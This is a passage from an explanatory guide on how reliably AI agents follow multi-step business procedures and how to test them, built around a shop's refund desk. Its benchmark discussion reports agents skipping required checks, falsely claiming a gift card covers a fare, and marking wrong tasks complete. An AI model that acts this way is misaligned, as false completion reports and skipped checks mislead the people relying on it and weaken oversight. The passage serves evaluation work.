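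The averages also don't fit the compounding formula. A 63% success rate over 5 steps implies a step accuracy of about 91%, and at that rate a model would complete a 95-step procedure about once in 6,500 attempts. The models completed one in five. The average combines gpt-oss-120b, which got 60% of all the procedures right, with Mistral-7B, which got 1.5%, and easy sums with huge products, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the models became more accurate as they went along. If one model always succeeded and another always failed, their average would be 50% at every length.

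The same thing can happen with a single model, because some tasks suit it and others don't. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The same can be true of single steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that skipped ahead at exactly the same point in several failed runs of a long calculation.

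Two refund agents could each handle 90% of cases correctly but fail for different reasons. One might have a 1% chance of error at each of the ten steps. The other might fail only when a customer describes a fault in words it always misreads, which one customer in ten does. If the shop added ten more steps of the same kind, the first agent's success rate would fall to 82%, while the second's would stay at 90% as long as the new steps involved no such wording. Running a failed case again would usually correct the first agent's error but never the second's. The shop could therefore tell the agents apart by running the same cases several times, but not from the 90% success rate alone.

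Errors within a run can also be connected. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traces a 64-step calculation in which later steps reuse earlier results. The model got 45 steps wrong, but in 26 of them it only passed on an earlier mistake. In the other 19 it failed to supply a value the step needed, and it made no separate arithmetic errors. Counting every wrong step gives a step accuracy of 30%, while counting only the other 19 as errors gives 70%. An agent that copies $240 as $140 will likewise carry that error into the approval check, the read-back and the refund.

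### Half-lives and hazard rates

METR's data prompted a version of the compounding formula that uses time instead of steps. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided they haven't failed already. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If $T_{50}$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

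$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The formula predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and that the 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The predicted 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

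Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. He warned in a footnote that if some tasks were harder per minute than others, averaging over them would make the hazard rate seem to fall as tasks got longer.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

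$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which suggested that an agent that had got through the early part of a task was less likely to fail later.

For a given 50% horizon, a hazard that falls over time shortens the tasks an agent can do very reliably. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 104 seconds. With $k = 0.6$, the limit would be about 6 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

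The problem in Ord's footnote applies to the declining hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks can produce the kind of curve that Hamilton fitted even if the hazard is constant within each task, or rises during every task. A curve based on one success rate per task length can't distinguish these cases, however precise the measurements.

Repeated runs of the same task can, under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant, an agent that has to pass the same 30-minute task twice faces as much risk as on one 60-minute task of equal difficulty per minute. More generally, if $S(t)$ is the average success rate on tasks of length $t$, the chance of passing a task twice is

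$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

If agents pass both of two tasks of a given length more often than they pass one task of double that length, then $k$ is above 1 and the hazard is rising. Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, which did not show a declining hazard for any model. The records suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed real people doing.

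The test assumes, among other things, that long tasks aren't harder per minute than short ones. If they are, the apparent rise could come from the choice of tasks rather than a change in the agent during a run. Zhao suggests settling this by testing the same task at several lengths, as the running-sum experiment does. For now, nobody can safely infer an agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon, so a company that needs 99% success has to test at that level, on its own procedure.

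### What recovery does to the formula

The compounding formula treats every error as final, but an agent may notice that it looked up the wrong order and try again. If it repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of an error-free outcome becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs none of its errors completes a 50-step procedure correctly 61% of the time. Repairing half of its errors raises the success rate to 78%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%, the same rate as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

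The evidence suggests that agents correct too few of their mistakes on their own. In the arithmetic test, Panda and colleagues also counted a procedure as correct if any answer in the reply was right, not just the first. This raised average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the models almost never replaced a wrong first answer with the right one. The comparison doesn't capture corrections they made before giving their first answer.

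*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came early, about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run that an agent rescued. A language model did the annotation. The study can't give a value for $r$, but it shows that the information needed for a repair was often already in the context.

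Telling a model to check its own work often helps little. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their running total on every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

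Outside information works better. In a follow-up to the ledger test, Serval added 10 to the model's count partway through. Without reminders, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. The reminders came from a program that kept the true count, as a program at the refund desk would keep a record of completed steps.

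Another approach is to take a vote at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, into single moves. A fresh model call, which saw only what it needed for that move, proposed each one. The system kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the winner is right with probability

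$$p_{\text{vote}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes raises the accuracy of each step to about 99.99%. The success rate over 50 steps then rises from 61% to 99.5%. The researchers' system used this method to complete more than a million moves without an error.

Majority voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum. They took the votes within one continuing conversation, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave every call a clean context. That difference probably matters, because *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating the steps from each other helps long runs more than shortening the context alone.

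The method needs predefined steps and answers that a program can compare. It also works only if the right answer is the model's most likely one at every step. If the model usually misreads "they're not very loud", more votes will make the wrong refusal more likely. The vote also has to come before any mutating action.

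## Why branches, remembered facts and crowded instructions cause errors

Two procedures with the same number of steps can have very different error rates. A step is harder if it has forty possible outcomes rather than two, or if it relies on something the customer mentioned at the start rather than on the previous result. Error rates also depend on how many rules apply at once and the order in which the model receives the facts.

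### Many options at one step

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested models on finite-state machines, which are procedures made entirely of branches. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a list of rules gives the next state for every combination of state and action. The states were nouns and the actions were adjectives, as in "From cat, on action red, go to desk", so a model couldn't guess a rule from the meaning of the words. The instructions contained every rule, and on each turn the model received an action and had to reply with the new state.

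Two of the machines had 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of about 50% on the two-state machine, roughly what guessing would achieve, and 100% on the 40-state machine. Qwen3-235B also did much better with 40 states.

The paper defines scoring in two ways, and how bad 50% is depends on which one is used. If a run counts as correct only when it contains no mistakes, 50% after 50 steps implies 98.6% accuracy per step. If only the latest state has to be right, 50% is no better than guessing.

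Samiei and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble finding the right rule rather than remembering the state. In the two-state machine, the model has to pick from 40 rules that start from the same state, whereas in the other machine only two rules start from any given state. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the model narrows the search by state first. If it started with the action, the two-state machine should be easier, because each action appears in only two of its rules. Listing the rules by action instead of by state would test the explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment. The SOP-Maze results are consistent with it, since the best model scored half as much on wide scenarios as on deep ones, though those scenarios also differed in other respects.

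The paper recommends designing workflows with many simple decisions instead of a few complex ones, but more decisions mean more chances to go wrong. Suppose the shop sorts returns into 40 categories. Six yes-or-no questions are enough to tell them apart, and if the model answers each with 99% accuracy, it will get all six right 94% of the time. Splitting the decision therefore helps only if the model is less than 94% accurate when picking from the full list.

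Branches also mean the next instruction to follow often isn't the next one on the page. For an unwanted $45 item returned within the week, the agent has to skip from step 4 to step 7. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Emory University, had six open models answer quiz questions either in sequence or in an order that jumped around the list. Jumping cut accuracy by up to 72%, and about 33% to 60% of the failures came from breaking the order rather than getting the facts wrong. *LogicIF* (2025) tested instructions with more elaborate control flow, and most popular models followed fewer than 60% of them correctly, though reasoning before answering helped.

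### Two steps in one reply

Samiei and colleagues also sent models two actions at once, on a small machine with 4 states and 5 actions. To answer, a model had to work out the state after the first action and use it to look up the second rule, and accuracy collapsed. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it recorded the intermediate state before moving on and did much better, but it used more tokens.

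Writing helps because most language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, the model can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, but only later layers can use the result. Before writing a token, a model with 60 layers can therefore carry out at most 60 rounds of computation in which each round depends on the last. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input adds computation within each round but doesn't add rounds. To get more rounds, the model has to write a token and then read it back.

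Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer that answers immediately can't simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of unlimited length. It can simulate them all if it can first write intermediate tokens in proportion to the input's length. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of that length, they add little to what the transformer can compute.

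He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a long series of shuffles, a task similar to following cups in a shell game. Models that wrote down the running result after every shuffle were right at every length tested. When the researchers erased those notes before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Erasing the written reasoning of larger open models also lowered their accuracy on mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points.

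### The depth limit and skipped business steps

The theory describes what happens as the input grows without limit, while the refund procedure has ten steps and a large model has dozens of layers. So the theory doesn't imply that agents skip steps in a refund because transformers can't follow long procedures. Looking up two rules in a row needs very few layers, so the collapse at two actions probably reflects what those models had learned to do in one pass, not the limit of their architecture.

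An agent also writes a tool call or message at nearly every step, and it can read these back later. In the termination case from HANDBOOK.md, GPT-5.5 acted against the result of its own search even at its highest reasoning setting, and it isn't clear that more computation would have changed that.

The facts in a refund are also of an easy kind. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts the updates a model may have to track into four levels:

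| Update | In code | In a business procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | `x = 4`, never changed | The order's purchase date |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The customer meant a different order |
| Based on its own old value | `x = x + 5` | The balance left on an insurance policy |
| Swapped with another value | `x, y = y, x` | Two staff members trade shifts |

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on sequences of such updates. All four did well on facts written once or overwritten. On the other two kinds of update, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Almost everything the refund desk has to remember is written once or overwritten, so this weakness doesn't explain a missing receipt. It does matter for an insurance claim with hundreds of payments against one limit, where code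 should do the subtraction.

### Exact values over 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian tested whether a model could carry exact values through a very long procedure. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code called a digest. The computation keeps four large numbers and changes them over 64 rounds. The whole procedure takes 196 tool calls, with three for each round, two to set up and two to finish.

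In the basic version, the tools did the arithmetic without error. The model had to make the calls in the right order, copy the numbers accurately from one call to the next, and move the four numbers to new positions after every round. A single wrong digit would make the digest wrong. The researchers used texts whose digests the model was unlikely to have memorised.

On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. An MD5 digest is practically impossible to guess, so the model must have completed the procedure many times. Pai and Xian conclude that a model with the right context can run a long, exact workflow itself, without a hand-built controller.

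The model's success rate falls to 20% (21 of 105 runs) when the count includes another 71 runs in the same provider's logs that never produced a digest. In some of these the model looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that somebody aborted. On a second provider's servers, two runs produced a digest, both wrong, and another 71 produced none.

By the compounding formula, a 62% success rate over 196 calls corresponds to about one error in 400 calls, and a 20% success rate to about one in 120. The true error rate on the first provider is probably between these, because not all of the aborted runs should count against the model. Either error rate would be good enough for most ten-step refunds if their steps were as mechanical as MD5's.

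For somebody approving a refund system, the 13 wrong digests are more worrying than the 71 runs that produced none. An operator can see that a run hasn't finished and start it again. A wrong digest looks like a right one, and the researchers could tell them apart only because ordinary code had computed the correct answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can drive a long procedure, but not letting it do so unchecked. Current frontier models are much stronger than gpt-oss-120b and would probably make fewer errors, but the MD5 procedure has no customers, ambiguous wording or branches that depend on judgement.

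The model's success also depended on whether the surrounding software sent its earlier reasoning back with the next request. gpt-oss-120b writes this reasoning in a separate channel. When the software left it out, success collapsed, even with the same model, instructions and input. Moving the identical text into the visible part of the reply didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Some providers' systems reject the reasoning channel as input, so a company could make its agent much less reliable by changing provider, even if it kept the same model and prompt.

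The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions after a round. This resembles the swaps that the frontier models got wrong on long inputs, but the refund procedure involves nothing similar. In a harder version of the test, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, with three votes on each operation. Runs in which the first copy had mixed up its numbers still failed, even after all of that arithmetic was corrected.

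Another mistake, skipping a run of steps, is more like one that could happen in office work. In seven long runs, all unsuccessful, the model went straight from round 39 to round 48. MD5's rounds come in four blocks of 16, so it skipped the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second block. Each skip leaves out 24 tool calls, but the remaining calls are all valid individually, so no tool returns an error. Voting wouldn't reliably fix a mistake that recurs at the same place, but a program that stored the round number would catch it immediately.

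### Many instructions at once

Besides a list of steps, a company's instructions to an agent usually include standing rules, such as to answer in the customer's language, to keep replies under a certain length and never to promise a delivery date. Only one or two of the refund steps apply at a given moment, but every reply has to follow all the standing rules.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, a simple task called IFScale. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 98% of the words when there were 100, but only 69% when there were 500. GPT-4o included only 49% when there were 100. As the lists grew, models mostly left words out instead of using them in the wrong form. With 150 to 200 words, they were also more likely to miss those near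 the end of the list. That bias faded in longer lists, where they missed words throughout.

These limits are now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize concludes that companies can now put very long instructions in a single prompt, but warns that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

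Language models often fail to follow every rule when given several together. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models up to 12 rules at once, drawn from 36 kinds, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a particular letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

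The same model can thus include 5,000 required words in a text and still fail at following seven rules. A likely reason is that a required word only has to appear once, whereas a limit on sentence length applies until the end. Vasileva found that as more rules were added, compliance fell fastest for rules that need continuous tracking and hardly fell for simple yes-or-no choices. At the refund desk, the agent has to track "keep the reply under 80 words" throughout the reply, but it can follow "mention the 30-day limit" in one sentence.

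Given eight rules, the models satisfied any one rule about 41% of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures within each model were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying every rule was roughly the product of the individual chances. The 5.7% is well above 41% to the eighth power because, as with the long arithmetic procedures, the average mixes strong and weak models. Asking models to plan before writing did not change how many rules they could handle. Letting them correct their work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two.

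*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested longer lists of rules, mostly words that a short essay had to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better but fell to 2% with 80. Some of the difficulty may come from fitting dozens of required words into a short essay, which a refund desk doesn't have to do.

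Eliav also compared rules laid out as headings and bullets, plain text, prose and tables, and found no layout reliably better. Moving the rules from the system's instructions to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. A team can test such changes on its own model, but no general rule predicts which will work. Reducing the number of rules that apply to each reply is more likely to help, as the simplified routing task in SOP-Maze also suggested.

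### Facts that arrive over several messages

Customers rarely give all the relevant facts at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took tasks that models usually did well, including programming and mathematics problems, and split each one into pieces. In one example, the first message is only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages give, one at a time, how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

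The 15 models averaged about 90% when they received the whole task in one message and 65% when it arrived in pieces, even though the divided version gave them several chances to answer and ended as soon as one answer was right. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations.

On the same task, each model's best runs were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs grew a great deal. The models could still do the tasks, but whether they did depended much more on how a particular conversation went. They often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after new facts had contradicted it.

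Later studies confirm the drop but differ on its cause. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in ten models answering factual questions, with scores falling by 17% without a search tool and by 12% to 16% with one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. They report that a method designed to correct this misjudgment substantially reduces the drop.

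*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) puts more weight on the model's own earlier replies. In some conversations, models that had failed with their earlier replies in the context succeeded when those replies were removed. In some cases, a detail the model had invented in one turn carried through several later turns and produced a wrong answer. The two explanations are compatible, since a vague opening message can lead the model to guess, and the guess then stays in the context. The second explanation resembles self-conditioning, except that the early reply may have been a reasonable guess when the model wrote it.

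Scattered instructions cause similar trouble. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), users gave instructions at different points in a long conversation. Repeating all of them at the end of the context raised the models' compliance by an average of 22 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 77% to 97%. Those models are old, but a gain this large from repetition alone suggests that much of the problem was finding the instructions rather than following them.

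The refund desk faces this risk at step 4. Suppose a customer begins with "I'd like to return some headphones." The agent finds that the order is 41 days old and replies that the return period has ended. The customer then writes that the headphones crackle. The context now contains every fact the agent needs to take the correct branch, but it also contains the agent's refusal, which makes the wrong branch more likely. The shop can reduce this risk by having the agent ask whether anything is wrong with the item before it compares the dates.

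## Measuring how well a model follows a procedure

A shop can test whether that extra question helps by running the same conversations with and without it. A larger test of the same kind can show whether a model is good enough for the refund procedure. The shop can't tell this from public scores, because success on one procedure doesn't guarantee success on another. In the 2026 edition of Amazon's SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues report that the best pairing of model and agent design for patient intake got every task right, while the best pairing for vetting business customers got fewer than 60% right.

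### Turning the procedure into test cases

The work begins with a list of every path through the procedure. Eight paths through the refund procedure end in a refund, because a case may or may not require a photo, may or may not require the manager's approval, and may end in store credit or a card refund. Another eight run the same way until the customer declines at step 8. Steps 3 and 4 add one refusal each, and the manager can turn down a case with or without a photo, which adds two more paths and brings the total to 20. Listing the paths also reveals cases the procedure doesn't cover, such as an order that nobody can find or a photo in which nothing looks wrong. Somebody at the shop has to decide how to handle those cases before anybody can test them.

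For a longer procedure, a program can list every route. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind called JourneyBench, in which each procedure is a graph, with tasks as nodes and conditions on the arrows between them. For each route through the graph, the program fixes the tools' replies in advance so that a correct agent will follow that route. Each route yields up to three kinds of case: one in which everything works, one in which the customer withholds something the agent needs, and one in which a tool fails. In the last two, the agent should make the calls that are still possible and then stop.

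Many of the errors show up in these awkward cases. GPT-4o, with the whole procedure in its instructions, averaged 0.87 out of 1 when everything worked, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when information was missing. A refund test with only cooperative customers would therefore overstate how well the model follows the procedure. The test should include a customer who won't send a photo and an approval system that doesn't respond.

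The test also needs cases that must end in refusal. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from Amazon's project of a similar name, generates these systematically. *AgentOrca* (2025), the first version of the paper, gives the example of booking a driving test, which requires that the applicant is over 16, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. The agent must make the booking if all three conditions hold and refuse otherwise. Changing one condition at a time shows which check the agent misses.

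Two cases involving the 41-day-old headphones make a good pair of this kind, one with a customer who reports a crackle and one with a customer who dislikes the colour. The shop should report separate scores for cases that call for action and cases that call for refusal, because an agent can pass every case of one type by approving everybody or refusing everybody.

Besides covering each path, the test cases should include the ways customers complicate a case. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a useful mix of 132 customer-service cases. In 71, the agent must approve or refuse according to a rule, and in 34 it must escalate. The rest are 12 cases in which the customer misremembers a fact, 10 in which the customer must prove their identity first, and 5 in which the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. For the refund desk, one such case would be a customer who insists that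 a 41-day-old order arrived three weeks ago. Other cases should test the limits, at 30 and 31 days and at $200 and $200.01, and some should use vague wording such as "they're not very loud".

### Scoring the outcome and the process

According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a test case in this field usually contains a description of the customer's situation, a starting database and the agent's expected behaviour, sometimes with a list of tool calls. For the headphones, the expected final state is one $240 store-credit refund on order A173, one receipt, one log entry and no other changes. The last condition catches unauthorised vouchers and duplicate refunds.

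The case also needs a required order of events. The refund call must come after the order lookup, the photo, the manager's approval and the customer's consent. Benchmarks differ in how strictly they enforce order. JourneyBench gives a conversation zero for any missing, extra or misplaced tool call, and otherwise scores the share of inputs the agent got right. SOPBench uses a graph of prerequisites, which requires only that every necessary check came before the action that depends on it. An exact match catches unnecessary steps but also fails an agent for looking up the same order twice. The refund desk could use prerequisites for lookups and exact counts for actions that change data.

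A program can now give two scores. The outcome score is the share of runs that end in the expected final state. The process score is the share of runs in which every required event happened, in a permitted order, and no forbidden event did. The program reads the trace and the database, not the agent's closing message, which Panavas and colleagues found unreliable. It can check even consent without a model if the person who wrote the case also scripted the customer's reply. Some rules, such as those about tone, are harder to code. For these, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them, though the shop would have to test the checker too.

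The test tools should let the agent break the rules. In τ-bench, a widely used family of customer-service tests from the company Sierra, some tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of the failures it observed on a set of τ²-bench airline tasks were silent, meaning that the conversation looked correct but the database was wrong.

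If a tool blocks a forbidden action, the final state stays correct and the error may not affect the score. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an airline test in which an agent claimed that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference. A checking model accepted the claim and authorised the payment, but the airline's system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. The database never changed, so the task counted as a success in all four trials. Test software should therefore record attempted actions as well as completed ones.

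### Repeated runs and pass^k

Because a model can handle the same case correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, one run per case isn't enough. Pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time,

$$\text{pass}^8 = 0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

so the agent gets through eight attempts in a row only about 43% of the time.

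Testers can estimate pass^k for one task from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded, a method that *CAST* (2026) uses. The estimate is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ were all successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose the agent handles the headphones correctly in seven runs out of eight. Four runs picked at random from those eight have a 50% chance of all being correct, so the estimate of pass^4 for this task is 50%. The score for the whole test is the average of these estimates over all the tasks.

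The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. Of the two 90% refund agents compared earlier, the one that errs at random has a pass^8 of 43%, while the one that always misreads the same tenth of customers has a pass^8 of 90%. An agent that averages 90% per run can have any pass^8 between these two values. But both refund agents have a 43% chance of correctly serving all of eight different customers picked at random.

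Real results lie between the extremes. On τ-Banking, a test from the τ-bench family, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks per attempt and had a pass^4 of 20.6%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been about 2%, so much of its failure came from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose the shop wants to claim that the agent mishandles fewer than 1% of cases. If the true failure rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-f)^n$. At a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Seeing them therefore rules out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is

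$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. Each failure increases the number of runs needed. To support the 1% claim, the shop needs about 475 runs if one fails and about 630 if two do. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence. If the shop changes the agent after a failure, it needs new runs, preferably on new cases.

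Running 30 conversations ten times each also produces 300 runs, but it is a much weaker test for unknown failures. Suppose one customer in a hundred uses wording that the agent always misreads. A set of 300 different conversations has a 95% chance of including such a customer, while a set of 30 has only a 26% chance, however often the shop repeats them. Repetition is still useful for diagnosing a known failure.

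The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the shop spreads 300 runs evenly over the 20 paths, each path gets 15, and 15 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on that path. To estimate how many customers the agent will mishandle overall, the shop should sample cases in proportion to how often they occur. It should then separately test the branches where mistakes do the most harm, for example with 300 cases in which the manager says no.

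Running these tests can be inexpensive. Balaji and colleagues report a cost of $389 for experiments covering 703 test cases, four models and two agent designs. Newer models that reason at length may cost more per conversation, and writing several hundred realistic cases takes staff time.

### Correct outcomes that hide a skipped check

An agent can reach the right final state by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, and if the customer told the truth, the final database is correct. In another scenario, a clinic's patient claims to be a Gold member, and nearly every agent calculates the discount without checking the membership. Scoring only the outcome reveals these skipped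 checks only when the customer or patient lies or misremembers.

To detect these cases, the researchers used code that states what must be true before each mutating action. A program runs this code at the point where the agent acted. For each fact the code uses, such as the booking date, the program searches the earlier trace for a lookup that returned it. If any lookup is missing and the final state is correct, the run counts as a near miss.

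Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed something. A model's failure rate was a poor guide to its rate of near misses. Gemini 3 Pro failed the fewest runs, 23%, but had near misses in 14% of the runs in which it changed something. The open model gpt-oss-120b failed 40% of its runs but had near misses in under 9% of those with changes. Each near-miss rate is based on fewer than 20 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

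The most frequently skipped check was whether a new flight was still available. The researchers had added the tool for this check to the original test, so the rate may partly reflect their changes. Their detector's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote its search code. The version they adopted made no mistakes on about 400 runs that one of the researchers labelled by hand. With code from another model, only 35% to 41% of the flagged runs were real near misses. A company that builds such a detector should compare it with hand-labelled traces before using it.

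At the refund desk, a customer might return an unwanted $45 mug and say "I bought it last week". If the agent issues the refund without opening the order, the outcome is still right if what the customer said is true. The process score detects the skipped step because it requires the order lookup before the refund.

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that critical applications should always be scored on their process as well as their answers. The researchers gave research agents a question about a Formula One race, with a checklist of required steps that included running code to add up the drivers' points. GPT-4.1 added the points without code, answered correctly, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for compliance but picked the wrong drivers and gave a wrong answer. The study covered only 20 questions, none involving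 a business procedure, but it shows that neither score can replace the other.

An evaluator must also decide which skipped steps to penalize. A model that skips the calculator but still gets the right total may do no harm. Gritta and colleagues therefore give more weight to riskier omissions. For the refund desk, a run should fail if the agent skips an approval, but skipping a lookup it didn't need should at most lower the score.

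### What the public benchmarks measure

The main public tests grade different things, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Benchmark | Size | What a run must get right | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Over 900 cases in 7 domains | No forbidden action, the right final database, and every required check before acting | 30% to 50% for many strong models of mid-2025 |
| SOP-Bench | 2,411 tasks in 12 domains | The final output | 72% on average for the best pairing |
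| τ-bench: airline, retail, telecom | 165 tasks in the original airline and retail sets | The final database and, in the original sets, the facts the customer asked for | Above 80% for leading models |
| τ-Banking | 698 company documents | The final database | 51% for the top model in December 2026 |
| JourneyBench | 703 conversations in 3 domains | The exact sequence of tool calls and their inputs | 0.56 out of 1 for GPT-4o |

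SOPBench has the most thorough grading. Li and colleagues keep two versions of each procedure, one in plain language for the agent and one in code for the grader. The coded version flags forbidden actions and produces the correct final database. The grader also uses a graph of prerequisites to detect when an agent guesses correctly without checking. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high scored higher than other strong models, which typically scored 30% to 50%. Those scores are old, although Yu and colleagues used the benchmark again on six models in July 2026. The procedures are also short, with fewer than three conditions per action on average in the first version.

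SOP-Bench has longer procedures, written by industry experts, but simpler grading. Its tools return stored answers, and a program checks only the agent's final output. One fraud procedure has just three possible outcomes, so an agent could sometimes pass by guessing. Completion rate is also a poor measure of success. Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure as complete, but got 72% right on average in its better setup.

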